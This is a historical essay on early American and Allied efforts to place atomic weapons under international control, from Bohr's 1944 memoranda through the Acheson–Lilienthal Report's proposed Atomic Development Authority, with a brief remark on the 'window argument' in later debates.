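# The Baruch Plan and the failure of international control of atomic weapons, 1944–1949

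## What an atomic bomb required and what international control meant

The Baruch Plan was the first formal American proposal for the international control of atomic energy. Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier who had advised presidents since the First World War, presented it to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. It called for an international body that would own or manage the world's uranium and the plants that turn uranium into bomb material. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, would give them up once that system was in place. Five days later the Soviet Union proposed banning atomic weapons first and setting up supervision afterwards. The Department of Energy's history of the talks, *Negotiating International Control*, reports that neither government compromised in the months that followed. In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its own atomic bomb.

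People in the 1940s used "international control" to mean any arrangement that would put atomic weapons, and the materials and plants that make them, under binding international rules or an international owner. Under rules, each country keeps its own mines and reactors, promises not to make bombs with them, and perhaps admits inspectors. An international owner takes over the mines and reactors, and countries may not run their own. Both ideas seemed practical in 1946 largely because of what it takes to build a bomb.

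### Fission, uranium and plutonium

An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission. In August 1945 the American government published an account of the bomb project, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, in which the physicist Henry Smyth described fission as the splitting of atomic nuclei into fragments with an enormous release of energy. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, the wartime American bomb programme, explained it more plainly in *Atomic Fission Bombs* (1945), a memorandum for Secretary of War Henry Stimson. When a free neutron strikes an atom of uranium-235, Groves wrote, the atom breaks in two, gives off energy and frees more neutrons. Those neutrons can split further atoms, producing a self-sustaining chain reaction. In a bomb this reaction must grow almost instantly, rather than hold steady as it does in a power station.

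An atomic bomb needs a fissile material, either uranium-235 or plutonium, that can sustain a chain reaction. Uranium-235 is one of uranium's isotopes, which are forms of the element that differ slightly in weight, and it makes up less than one per cent of natural uranium. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction by itself but can capture a neutron and turn into plutonium. The United States used both fissile materials in August 1945, dropping a uranium bomb on Hiroshima and a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki. The historian of science Alex Wellerstein explains the difference in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Alex Wellerstein's Interview* (2013).

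Both materials start from uranium ore, and from there the routes part.

To get uranium-235, engineers have to separate it from the uranium-238 around it. The two isotopes are chemically alike, so the separation has to be physical. Raising the share of uranium-235 in this way is called enrichment. By the spring of 1945, the Manhattan Project had three methods of enrichment at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, housed in some of the largest industrial buildings of the war. Gas diffusion and thermal diffusion produced partly enriched uranium, and electromagnetic separation completed the enrichment.

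Plutonium comes from a reactor, then called a "pile". The early ones were blocks of graphite stacked into a large cube, with tubes running through it that held cylinders of uranium. Atoms of uranium-235 split, and some of the neutrons they freed turned uranium-238 into plutonium. Because plutonium is a different element from uranium, a chemical plant could then separate the two. The United States did this at Hanford, in Washington State. Trucks carried Hanford's plutonium once a week to Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that built the bombs (Wellerstein 2025, *Manhattan Project fissile material inventories*).

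### Why mines and plants were the points of control

Early in 1946 five consultants to the State Department worked out what these facts meant for a treaty. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, argued that the problem of control was limited because uranium was the only natural substance able to maintain a chain reaction. The consultants expected no discovery to change this. They wrote that protection against misuse would be vastly harder if anyone could get atomic energy from clay or iron. Newspapers had attributed to a high official the view that energy from clay was on its way. Thorium, a metal slightly more abundant than uranium, could also yield bomb material, but only to someone who already had a fairly large amount of uranium.

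The consultants divided making a bomb into three problems: supplying the raw materials, producing fissile material, and turning that material into weapons. They called any activity that solved one of these problems dangerous. Mining and the production of fissile material were the easiest of these activities for an outside authority to control. A mine has to be where the ore is. An enrichment plant of the Oak Ridge type was, in the consultants' words, "huge and bulky in the extreme", and it used enormous amounts of electricity. They added that this size was "not a law of nature" and that someone might one day find a way to enrich uranium in a smaller plant.

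The ore seemed to favour control too. *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026), a history from the Los Alamos laboratory's own journal, names the two mines people considered most important: Shinkolobwe in the Belgian Congo, whose ore was typically 65 per cent uranium, and Jáchymov in Czechoslovakia. Summerscales writes that people of the time thought uranium ore was rare. Barnard and colleagues, however, knew that uranium occurs in many parts of the world, and they expected prospectors to find many new sources. They thought only rich deposits were unusual, because these needed special geological conditions. By the 1950s prospectors had found so much more ore that controlling every mine was no longer plausible. Barnard and colleagues had asked only for arrangements that would stay valid for "the next decade or two", but even that proved too optimistic for ore.

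Knowledge was much harder to control than materials. Competent scientists around the world already understood the basic physics, and countries also wanted the industry behind the bomb for ordinary reasons. But without raw uranium, as Wellerstein writes in a passage that Summerscales quotes, "no amount of knowledge could possibly make an atomic bomb". A country might still be able to cheat. Barnard and colleagues were certain that a bomb took a vast scientific and industrial effort, but they expressly declined to claim that nobody could hide such an effort. They thought only that governments could take measures to reduce the danger.

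### Electric power from the same materials

A treaty banning all of this would also have blocked a new source of energy, because the chain reaction that makes plutonium gives off heat that can drive a generator. In the opening section of *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, reproduced by Atomic Archive, the consultants wrote that atomic development for peaceful purposes and for bombs was "in much of their course interchangeable and interdependent".

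The value of atomic power was still a guess. Barnard and colleagues relied on an estimate that a panel of four physicists, Arthur Compton, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Robert Oppenheimer, had given to a committee of the Secretary of War. The panel saw no serious obstacle to large power units and expected working ones within a few years. It expected them to supplement coal and oil, and saw no prospect of atomic aircraft or cars. It also suspected that atomic energy would prove more valuable for research than for power, and that its greatest benefit might be in treating diseases such as cancer. The forecast was fairly sober by the standards of 1945, but it was enough to make governments want reactors.

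So a ban on bombs alone was not enough. A country could sign the ban, build reactors for electricity, and end up with a stock of plutonium and a staff who knew how to make more. Only its promise would then keep it from using the plutonium in a weapon. Anyone designing international control therefore had to decide what would happen to a whole industry, most of which did not exist yet. The consultants proposed an international body, the Atomic Development Authority, that would carry out the dangerous activities itself.

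### The position at the end of 1945

The atomic monopoly, the period in which only the United States had atomic bombs, began with the first test in July 1945. The United States had very few bombs at the end of that year, though published counts differ. The Department of Energy's *DOE Fact Stockpile 1993* (1993) lists two for 1945 and nine for 1946. Gartner, in *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, a table in a standard collection of American historical statistics, gives six and eleven. The lower figures are more credible because they are the government's own. Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary released the early stockpile numbers in 1993, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* (2013).

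Neither count is a good measure of what the United States could have built. Wellerstein used declassified copies of the Manhattan Project's secret official history to estimate how much fissile material the project produced. His plutonium figures are rough because he had to read them off a barely legible microfilm graph. Even so, by the end of 1945 the project had made enough material for several times as many bombs as it had in stock, not counting the three it had already exploded. The plants kept running throughout the negotiations.

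Only the United States had a bomb or the material for one. Britain had taken part in the Manhattan Project, and the German programme had ended with Germany's defeat. That left the Soviet Union, which was secretly working on a bomb, with the help of information that spies had taken from Los Alamos, while its diplomats discussed how to control atomic energy.

### The Security Council and the veto

Those discussions took place in the United Nations, whose Charter was less than a year old when they began. The Security Council has the main responsibility for keeping the peace. Article 26, in the United Nations' *Chapter V*, also makes it responsible for drawing up plans to regulate armaments. The Council had eleven members in 1946 and has fifteen today. The five permanent members were the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China, and they or their successor states still hold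 those seats.

The voting rule gives these five permanent members a veto. The United Nations' *Article 27*, a study of the Council's early practice, gives the rule as it stood in 1946. A procedural decision needed seven votes from any members. Any other decision needed seven votes "including the concurring votes of the permanent members", so a vote against from any of the five defeated it, however many countries were in favour. A permanent member that dislikes a proposal but does not want to block it can abstain, as the United Nations' *Voting System* explains.

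The distinction between procedural and other matters decided the outcome of an early vote on an atomic question. On 10 July 1946 the Security Council considered whether to let Canada, which was not a member, join its discussion of the first report of the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission (UNAEC). The General Assembly had created the UNAEC that January to draw up proposals for international control. Nine members voted in favour of including Canada, one abstained, and the Soviet Union voted against. The Soviet delegate maintained that the matter was not procedural, which would have made his vote a veto. The majority held that it was procedural, and the Canadian representative took his seat.

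Punishing a country for breaking an atomic treaty would be a substantive decision, subject to the veto. The Charter required a party to a dispute to abstain from Council votes on peaceful settlement, but not from votes on enforcement. A permanent member caught making bombs could therefore veto every penalty, and the two countries that an atomic agreement most needed to bind, the United States and the Soviet Union, were both permanent members. Baruch wanted to remove the veto in such cases. The Soviet government saw the veto as protection, as its one sure way of stopping a measure it opposed. According to the Department of Energy history, most members of the General Assembly, where the majority decides, were closer to the United States than to the Soviet Union.

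### The window argument

The failure of the Baruch Plan has become a standard example in arguments about timing, most recently in arguments about artificial intelligence. The usual version is that agreement was possible while one country held the bomb and that the chance ended when a rival acquired it. This can be called the window argument. Something like it was already in the air in 1946, when Barnard and colleagues wrote that they wanted a workable plan before the arms race "attains such momentum that it cannot be stopped". The argument is really three claims:

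1. The American lead created a limited time for agreement.
2. That time ended with the Soviet test of August 1949.
3. A better policy within that time could have won agreement.

The claim about the American lead depends on the lead being temporary. In a passage that Atomic Archive reproduces, the consultants wrote that the monopoly "will inevitably disappear", but they admitted that this was controversial, because some people thought the American effort too large for any other country to match. If those people had been right, there would have been no deadline for reaching an agreement. The claim also depends on the lead making agreement easier. A country with the only bombs has something to offer, and there is no second arsenal to count or dismantle. But its rival has to stop work before it has anything to bargain with, and may prefer to catch up first and negotiate later.

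Treating August 1949 as the end of the chance for agreement also requires showing that the Soviet test changed what either government was willing to sign. That chance could have gone well before then. The Department of Energy history calls the Baruch Plan a dead letter by early 1947, more than two years before the test ended the American monopoly. The test may also have ruled out only one kind of agreement, in which an international owner takes over everything, and left room for more modest kinds.

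The claim that a better American policy could have secured international control is the hardest to check, because it concerns something that did not happen. Finding fault with how the United States handled the negotiations is fairly easy and proves little by itself. Anyone who makes the claim has to describe a different offer and show that an American president could have made it and got it through the Senate, and that Stalin would have accepted it and let inspectors verify his compliance.

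## The first proposals, 1944 to January 1946

Scientists and officials began proposing international control more than a year before the first atomic test. Those who made proposals in 1944 and 1945 agreed that other countries would eventually build the bomb. They disagreed about when to approach the Soviet Union, how much to tell it, and whether to deal with it directly or through the United Nations.

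### Bohr's approach to Churchill and Roosevelt

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in the autumn of 1943, and the British government told him about the secret bomb project. He met Churchill in May 1944 and Roosevelt in August. According to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), he suggested to both that the United States tell the Soviet Union about the project and open negotiations on controlling it.

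The meeting with Churchill left Bohr uneasy enough to write to him on 22 May. The letter, *Bohr Letter to Churchill* (1944), is very deferential. Bohr praised the Anglo-American partnership and left the decisions to "the statesmen alone". He gave one sentence to future competition and the problem of control, and did not mention the Soviet Union anywhere in the letter.

Bohr made his case in a memorandum for Roosevelt dated 3 July 1944, and published much of it in his *Open Letter to the United Nations* (1950). He wrote that the project, though immense, had proved smaller than anyone might have expected, and that the work kept revealing easier ways to make the materials. The American lead was therefore temporary, he argued, and without an agreement "a perpetual menace to human security" might outweigh it. Ordinary treaties would not be enough, because a country could prepare in secret. Governments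 would have to open their industry and even their military preparations to one another, and none would do that without a guarantee of common security in return.

Bohr thought that the need for so much trust was also a chance to build it, since governments could judge each other's sincerity by the concessions they were ready to make. He thought the chance was best while they were still fighting a common enemy and before the weapon was finished. In a second memorandum, of 24 March 1945, he warned that a later approach might have "the appearance of an attempt at coercion", which no great nation would accept. The first conversations would not have to disclose much, because each government had only to say what it would do if physics that everyone already knew in outline led to something that called for exceptional measures. Bohr suggested that scientists who had known each other before the war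 could make the first contact.

The July memorandum gave no specifics about how control would work. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, it left out stages, verification, raw materials and the disposal of existing plants and weapons. Bohr added some detail in March 1945, when he called for full access to scientific discoveries, international supervision of every major technical enterprise, and a standing committee of experts to keep the rules up to date. The passages he published do not specify when the United States would give up its bombs or what would happen to a country that refused to let inspectors into its factories.

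When Roosevelt and Churchill met at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home in New York State, in September 1944, they rejected the idea of telling the world about the bomb with a view to an international agreement. In their note of 19 September, *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944), they also promised each other full collaboration after the war ("Tube Alloys" was the British code name for the project). They ordered enquiries into Bohr to make sure that he leaked nothing, "particularly to the Russians".

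Three days later Roosevelt asked Vannevar Bush, who headed the American agency for wartime science, how far he could trust Bohr. Bush was one of the officials best placed to support Bohr, but he misunderstood the proposal. *Bush's Memo of Conference* (1944) describes nearly the opposite of what Bohr had written. Bush believed that Bohr wanted to disclose the project at once, use it as a threat against Germany, and have Britain and America control it and keep the peace after the war. Bohr's roundabout prose probably made his ideas harder to understand.

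### The Bush–Conant memorandum

Bush left that meeting worried that Roosevelt meant to share atomic energy with Britain and nobody else. His colleague James Conant, the president of Harvard, shared this fear. In a note of 25 September, Atomic Archive's *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944), Bush wrote that a closely held pact between the two countries might drive Russia to "extraordinary efforts" in secret and lead to a clash in perhaps twenty years. Stimson, the Secretary of War, was also disturbed. He doubted that anyone could hold the president's attention long enough to discuss the subject properly, but he accepted Bush's offer of a short paper.

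Bush and Conant delivered their proposal on 30 September 1944. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* reports that they expected the American and British lead to last no more than three or four years. They also warned of hydrogen bombs far more powerful than the weapons then under construction, which Burr (2005) lists among their chief concerns in *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II*. They thought that the United States could not monopolise the world's raw materials and that too much secrecy could set off an arms race with the Soviet Union. They therefore proposed to share scientific information with every country, keep manufacturing and military details secret, and have an international organisation carry out inspections. They did not work out what inspectors would look at or what the United States would do with its own bombs.

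A month later Bush tried an indirect approach. He hoped that a scheme for controlling biological weapons would serve as an "entering wedge" for control of the bomb. Officials could discuss biological weapons fairly openly because they seemed unlikely to matter in the current war. He imagined regular international conferences on epidemics and a central body collecting public health information. If biologists were in constant touch, he thought, there was a fair chance that a large secret weapons programme would be discovered. Wellerstein (2012), in *Biological Warfare*, finds this optimistic, and remarks that "an invitation to a conference is not a verification mechanism". A government could run a separate secret programme, or send scientists who were willing to lie. He makes the same objection to Bohr, but it is weaker against Bohr's memorandum of March 1945, which would have opened factories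 as well as conferences, and against the September paper, which called for inspectors.

Neither proposal became policy under Roosevelt. Stimson was not yet ready to press for international control, and Roosevelt died on 12 April 1945.

### From Stimson's briefing to the Franck Report

Harry Truman learned the full scope of the project on 25 April, thirteen days after he became president, when Stimson and Groves briefed him at the White House. They brought two papers. In one, Groves wrote that the United States would be much safer, and peace more likely, if it kept its lead in atomic weapons. In the other, *Memorandum discussed with the President* (1945), Stimson expected a bomb within four months and thought that no other nation could match the American position for some years. But he wrote that scientists in many countries already knew parts of the process, and that the United States would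 almost certainly not remain the only country with the bomb indefinitely. He also wrote that control would require more thorough inspection rights than governments had yet considered. He offered no plan for them, and asked Truman to set up a committee.

This became the Interim Committee, which Stimson chaired. On 31 May its members discussed whether to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb. Oppenheimer favoured raising the subject with Moscow in general terms, and General George Marshall, the Army chief of staff, wondered about inviting two Russian scientists to the first test. James Byrnes, who would soon be Secretary of State, objected that Stalin would then ask to join the partnership. The committee decided to stay ahead in research and production while trying to improve relations with Moscow. Stimson was undecided that month. Burr quotes diary entries from mid-May in which Stimson compared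 the American position to a "royal straight flush" and the bomb to a "master card" in diplomacy.

Scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory had already called for an international organisation to prevent nuclear war in a 1944 planning paper. In June 1945 seven scientists there, led by the physicist James Franck, wrote what became known as the Franck Report. The report argued that dropping the bomb on Japan without warning would reduce the chances of international control, because other countries would find it hard to trust an American proposal to ban such weapons. It recommended a demonstration in a desert or on a barren island, before observers from the United Nations. It also argued that early use would be an even worse idea if international control looked unlikely, because it would start the arms race sooner.

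Franck's group also said more about materials than Bohr or Bush and Conant had. It suggested placing international agents at uranium mines and allotting each country too little ore for large-scale production of fissile material. However, this limit would also prevent atomic power. If governments trusted each other more, countries could mine as much as they liked, as long as someone accounted for every pound. The group did not settle how to get a government to accept either system.

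Four physicists who advised the Interim Committee, Oppenheimer among them, reported on 16 June that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war and therefore accepted direct military use. They also recommended telling Russia, France and China about the bomb before it was used and asking for suggestions on how to cooperate. The United States dropped the first bomb on Japan seven weeks later without a demonstration or such consultations.

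### Stimson's September proposal and the cabinet

By September Stimson had changed his mind about the bomb as a master card. In *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* (1945), dated 11 September, he argued that the bomb "virtually dominated" relations with the Soviet Union. If the United States kept negotiating with the weapon "rather ostentatiously on our hip", he warned, the Soviets would grow more suspicious and work harder to build their own. He cared less about whether that took them four years or twenty than about whether they would be willing partners once they had it. At the Potsdam conference in July he had asked Truman whether it was safe to share the bomb with a police state. He still wanted the Soviet state to change, but he no longer believed that the bomb could force it to.

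Under his offer, the United States would stop making and improving bombs if Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to do likewise. It would impound the bombs it had, provided that none of the three would use one in war unless all three consented. They might also agree to share the benefits of atomic energy in industry and other peaceful uses. He insisted most that the proposal come directly from the United States, with British backing, because he thought Moscow would not take seriously a plan from a conference full of small countries. France and China could join afterwards, and the United Nations last.

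Stimson's September proposal relied on mutual promises and left out inspection, although in April he had told Truman that control would need unprecedented rights of inspection. He admitted that an early approach might help the Russians start production "a little sooner", but he thought embittering relations was the greater risk.

The cabinet discussed the question on 21 September, Stimson's last day in office. Dean Acheson, standing in for Byrnes, supported a direct approach to the Soviet Union, and so did Robert Patterson, who was about to replace Stimson. James Forrestal, the Secretary of the Navy, opposed it. The discussion soon turned into an argument about giving away the bomb, and newspapers reported that Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, had wanted to give the secret to Russia. Wallace replied that he had meant scientific information, not factory designs.

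Stimson caused some of this confusion himself. His covering letter spoke of "sharing the atomic bomb with Russia" and of Russia "sharing in the atomic weapon", and his memorandum proposed inviting the Soviets into a partnership. A cabinet member who remembered those phrases could reasonably have thought that he meant to hand over designs. He actually proposed stopping production, locking up the existing bombs and exchanging peaceful know-how. When Truman asked everyone present for written views, Patterson clarified in his *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman* that Stimson had not recommended revealing the secret ordnance procedures for making bombs to Russia or anyone else.

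### Whether there was an atomic secret to keep

In the quarrel over giving away the secret of the bomb, most scientists on the project thought the word "secret" was misleading, because the physics was not secret and Hiroshima had shown everyone that a bomb would work. Only the United States still knew the engineering: how to run the plants, which methods had failed, and how to build the weapon from the material the plants produced. Keeping that knowledge secret could slow a rival down, but Patterson reported that the scientists, industrialists and Army officers closest to the work had no doubt that Russia could make a bomb without American help, in four to twenty years.

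The project's existence was hard to hide. In early 1945, seven Indian scientists touring the United States asked to see the uranium enrichment plant in Tennessee. Security officers looked for a leak. According to Wellerstein's *Documents from Restricted Data*, the scientists said they had worked it out themselves, as any technical person might have.

The government was unsure how much information about the project to release. On 2 August, days before Hiroshima, officials argued sharply over whether to publish Smyth's account of the project, and members of the British delegation resisted publication. Truman approved it only after both bombs had fallen. In November a committee under the physicist Richard Tolman drew up rules for releasing wartime research. It treated the danger of releasing information as a matter of degree, whereas the wartime rules had treated it as all or nothing.

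Truman took a similar middle position in public on 8 October, when he told reporters that scientists everywhere already had the scientific knowledge but that the United States would not share the industrial know-how. This was consistent with Bush and Conant's advice a year earlier, except that they had also wanted international inspection.

### The declaration of November 1945 and Bush's stages

Truman dealt first with Britain and Canada, the wartime partners, instead of making the direct approach to Moscow that Stimson wanted. On 15 November 1945 he and the prime ministers Clement Attlee and Mackenzie King issued a joint declaration in Washington. They offered to exchange basic scientific information with any country that would do the same, but they would withhold detailed information on industrial uses until there were effective, enforceable safeguards, because much of it would also help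 in making a bomb. They asked the United Nations to set up a commission to work out the rest.

The declaration did not specify how the safeguards would work, and its three signatories had not consulted the Soviet Union. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu 1972), a study for the US Congress, dates Soviet involvement from the following month. Announcing terms before involving the Soviet Union was awkward, because Stimson had warned in September that an "Anglo-Saxon bloc" jointly holding the bomb would spur the Soviet Union to build its own.

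Earlier in November, Bush had given Byrnes a much fuller plan. Zaidi and Dafoe regard it as the first to divide control into stages:

1. A United Nations agency would spread scientific information, and scientists would have free access to basic research everywhere.
2. The United Nations would build up a system of inspection. Countries would gradually exchange information about raw materials and plants, ending with the most practical and closely guarded know-how, and would promise to use it only for commercial purposes.
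3. The United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses.

The stages offered a way for a country to begin cooperating without trusting its rival completely, a problem Bohr and Stimson had not addressed. Exchanging basic science carries little risk and shows whether the other side will keep a simple promise. Inspectors would already be at work by the time the United States gave up anything vital. But this order also required the Soviet Union to open its territory while the American bombs still existed, and to depend on American good faith for the last step.

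Byrnes took up a modified version of Bush's plan in December. He had been a hardliner on the bomb and the Soviet Union, but changed course after finding that the bomb did not make the Soviets easier to negotiate with. A State Department committee under Benjamin Cohen and Leo Pasvolsky turned the plan into a draft for the Moscow conference, with the important change that work on a later stage could begin before an earlier one was finished. This made the plan less rigid and gave the Soviet Union a better chance of seeing benefits early, but it also meant the United States might hand over technical information before inspection was complete.

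When Byrnes described his plans to leading senators before he left for Moscow, Tom Connally and Arthur Vandenberg objected that safeguards should be in place before any disclosure, and they took their complaint to Truman. The Cohen–Pasvolsky draft was a fairly modest concession, yet senators resisted it before the Soviet government had seen it. Their reaction bears on the claim that a more generous American policy could have succeeded, because a treaty would have needed the votes of two-thirds of the Senate.

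### The Moscow conference and Resolution 1(I)

The American, British and Soviet foreign ministers met in Moscow in the second half of December 1945. The Soviet government agreed to join in proposing a United Nations commission, with terms of reference taken almost word for word from the Washington declaration. The main Soviet condition was that the commission answer to the Security Council on matters of security. Byrnes accepted, which meant that any recommendation needing the Council's approval could be vetoed.

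On 24 January 1946 the General Assembly created the UNAEC in the first resolution it ever passed, Resolution 1(I). The commission consisted of the members of the Security Council, plus Canada whenever Canada was not on the Council. The Assembly told it to make specific proposals on four matters:

1. exchanging basic scientific information between all countries for peaceful ends;
2. controlling atomic energy as far as necessary to make sure that countries used it only for peaceful purposes;
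3. eliminating atomic weapons, and all other major weapons of mass destruction, from national armaments;
4. protecting countries that complied against violations and evasions, through inspection and other safeguards.

The resolution kept the principle that work should proceed in stages, each building confidence for the next. The two governments could both vote for it because it left the commission to decide whether the weapons had to be eliminated before or after the safeguards were working. Moscow had so far agreed only to negotiate.

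### An approach to Stalin before Hiroshima

According to the window argument, the chance for agreement ended in August 1949. If Bohr was right, the best moment came much earlier, before the United States had finished a bomb. Officials at the time already knew facts that supported much of his case. Bush told Roosevelt in September 1944 that scientists all over the world knew the general physics. On December 31, Stimson noted in his diary that he had told Roosevelt the Soviets were spying on the project, although he believed they had learned nothing important. Admitting that the project existed would therefore have revealed little. Keeping quiet also had a drawback, because the Soviets were already spying on the project and would notice that their allies had not mentioned it.

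Stimson knew the same facts but wanted to wait until the United States could get something real in exchange for its frankness. This was reasonable in 1944, when nobody knew whether the bomb would work or had a plan for controlling it. If Stalin had shown interest, Roosevelt would have had little to propose, since Bush did not write down his stages for international control until November 1945. News that success was near might also have pushed the Soviet programme forward, as Hiroshima did in August 1945. And a police state would find it especially hard to grant the openness that Bohr asked for. Bohr wrote that an understanding "could hardly fail to result" once governments had considered the alternative, but his memoranda contain no evidence about Stalin to support this.

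What people knew before Hiroshima gave them better reason to tell Stalin early than to expect him to agree. Historians still dispute whether an earlier approach would have changed his course. At Potsdam on 24 July 1945, Truman mentioned to Stalin that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force. He did not say that it was atomic or propose talks about controlling it, so the exchange did not test Bohr's idea.

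## The Acheson–Lilienthal Report, January to March 1946

When the General Assembly created the UNAEC in January 1946, the United States had no plan to put before it. Secretary of State James Byrnes had recently begun work on one, appointing a committee of five on 7 January to study what controls and safeguards the United States would need to protect itself. Under Secretary of State Dean Acheson chaired the committee. The other members were Bush, Conant, Groves and John McCloy, who had been an assistant secretary of war under Stimson.

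The committee met on 14 January and quickly widened its task. Its members saw that nobody could design safeguards without knowing what plan they were for, and they expected other countries to look to the American delegate for one. They wanted people who could work on a plan nearly full time, so on 23 January they appointed a board of five consultants.

### The board of consultants

David Lilienthal chaired the board, although Chester Barnard's name comes first on the title page. Lilienthal ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal agency that supplied the Manhattan Project with electricity. Barnard was president of the New Jersey Bell Telephone Company. Charles Thomas was a vice-president of the chemical company Monsanto and had advised the Manhattan Project on chemistry, and Harry Winne was in charge of engineering policy at General Electric. Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos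 during the war, was the only physicist. Nuclear Policy 101's *Lecture 5 Part 1* (2021) names him as the key author. The technical argument needed someone with his knowledge, but much of the text concerns how to staff, finance and oversee a large international enterprise, and the other four had experience running large organisations.

The board worked for just over seven weeks. Its members visited Oak Ridge and Los Alamos, questioned scientists, engineers and geologists, and had full access to the project's secrets. At first they expected only to list possible schemes with the strengths and limits of each. By the end they agreed on a single plan, and Barnard and colleagues thought that other people who studied the facts as closely would probably come to agree as well. This was optimistic, because although the five men had started far apart, they were all Americans, and none had to answer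 to a government that feared the United States.

Acheson's committee saw a first draft in early March and twice asked the board for more work. The consultants signed the final text on 16 March, Acheson passed it to Byrnes the next day, and the State Department published it on 28 March. In his foreword, Byrnes described it as a basis for discussion, not a statement of policy.

### Why inspectors could not enforce a ban

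The board began with the idea of a ban enforced by international inspectors, which seemed obvious to most people who had thought about the bomb. The consultants studied this idea with a committee of Manhattan Project specialists under Manson Benedict, who had helped design the gas diffusion plant at Oak Ridge. They concluded unanimously that inspection could not provide security if countries went on running their own atomic industries.

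Part of the trouble was technical, since peaceful and military work overlapped so much. The consultants did not think that guarding any single stage between the ore and the bomb would be reliable enough. Inspectors would have to watch every stage, on both the uranium and the plutonium routes, and know as much about each plant as the people running it. They would also need to do their own research to keep up with a new and changing field, because they could not look for a factory that used a principle they had never heard of, and its owner would have every reason to hide it.

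The inspectors would also be numerous and unwelcome. Barnard and colleagues repeated an estimate that a single diffusion plant in national hands would need 300 of them, but did not explain its basis. Inspectors would check people of every rank as well as meters and accounts. They would keep track of where scientists, engineers and probably students were working, and would see industrial secrets. The consultants thought Americans would dislike this as much as anyone. Each inspection would imply that the host country might be lying. Sooner or later some official would obstruct, threaten or bribe an inspector, or another government would accuse him of it, starting a new quarrel between the two governments.

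The board also doubted that capable people would want to be inspectors. It compared such a force to the squads that had enforced Prohibition, and described the motive for doing the work as "pathetically inadequate to their immense and dreary task". This is probably the weakest of its objections, since tax offices and customs services find competent staff for similar work. The objection about technical knowledge is stronger, because it would apply even to excellent inspectors if all they did was inspect.

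The consultants still called inspection a vital part of any system, but they looked for other measures that would leave inspectors with less to do.

### National rivalry and the visible violation

The consultants thought that competition between countries was a more basic problem than the shortage of good inspectors. If two rivals both ran power reactors under a ban on atomic weapons, each would know that the other had plutonium and could quickly break its promise, and that a surprise atomic attack might be devastating. Either government might start a secret programme merely because it suspected that the other had one. The consultants therefore believed that such a ban would encourage cheating.

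Countries would also compete for ore. Rich deposits of uranium were in fewer places than oil, and a country that wanted atomic power or weapons would try to get hold of them. Barnard and colleagues expected this rivalry to be much more intense than the existing one over oil. A treaty that allowed every country to keep building up its atomic industry would not remove the cause of the competition.

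The Acheson–Lilienthal Report proposed making it illegal for countries and their citizens to carry on dangerous atomic activities. An international body would do this work for everyone. No country could then lawfully gain an advantage by mining more uranium or building a bigger reactor, so countries would have less to compete for.

This would also change what counted as a violation. Any uranium mine, plutonium reactor or enrichment plant not run by the international body would be a violation from the day it opened, whatever its owner said it was for. The consultants called this a "red light". If countries were allowed to mine uranium for peaceful purposes, an inspector who found a mine would have to follow the ore through the refinery and the reactor to find out whether any of it went into a bomb. Under the proposal, other countries would not have to establish anyone's intentions and could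 respond years before there was a bomb.

Under the plan, someone would still have to find secret mines. The consultants admitted that a government might hide a single operation by camouflaging it or putting it somewhere remote. But they argued that a whole secret programme, from the ore to a useful number of bombs, would need so many large and unusual undertakings that it "should be impossible to hide". Elsewhere in the report, they declined to claim that such an effort could not be concealed. The two statements are compatible if the stronger one applies only once the international body is operating and every such undertaking is illegal, but confidence in the plan depends heavily on the stronger one.

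The consultants said much less about what should happen after a warning of a violation. They wrote that other countries should have time to take suitable action, alone or together, but proposed no penalties. Los Alamos National Laboratory describes enforcement under the report as based on transparency and cooperative security, with no immediate punishment, and concludes that the scheme depended on American and Soviet cooperation. Baruch later tried to fill this gap by proposing penalties that no country could veto.

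### The Atomic Development Authority

The Atomic Development Authority (ADA) would belong to the United Nations, but governments would create it through a separate charter. A UN body, possibly the Security Council, would oversee it much as a congressional committee oversees an American agency. The consultants did not write the charter because they thought governments would have to do this together, and that anything the consultants settled alone would carry little weight.

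The ADA's first job would be to gain control of the world's uranium and thorium. It would own or lease every useful deposit, do all the mining, run the refineries, own the stocks, and sell by-products such as radium and vanadium through ordinary commercial channels. Its geologists would keep surveying for new deposits. In the text that Atomic Archive reproduces, the consultants hoped the surveys would gradually rule out large areas and the geologists would need less access over time. But the ADA would always keep the right to return to any region if new knowledge made it necessary. Even for geological surveys, this would be a large concession from a government that wanted to keep its interior closed to foreigners.

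The ADA would also build, own and run the plants that produce fissile material, including reactors and chemical plants of the Hanford type and enrichment plants of the Oak Ridge type. It would own everything they made. The reactors would give off a great deal of heat, but the existing ones ran too cool to generate electricity, so one of the ADA's first research tasks would be to design reactors that could. The ADA might then supply electricity at the edge of the plant, or supply steam, and leave each country to decide how to distribute and use the power.

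The ADA's research would include atomic weapons. Nobody knew what new kinds of bomb were possible. Barnard and his colleagues thought it would be dangerous to remain ignorant or to ban further study, and worse to leave the research to rival governments. If someone discovered a way to make explosives from a different material, they wanted the ADA to know first, so that it could extend its controls.

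Countries and private companies would carry on the remaining work under licence. They would submit reactor designs to the ADA for approval and advice. The ADA would then lease them the fuel but keep ownership of it. The lease would give ADA staff a right to visit, and the visitors would be working scientists and engineers who could help the operators with technical problems. The consultants meant this arrangement to avoid the drawbacks of a pure police force. The work would attract better people, who would know the latest techniques because they were developing them, and the operators would have some reason to welcome them.

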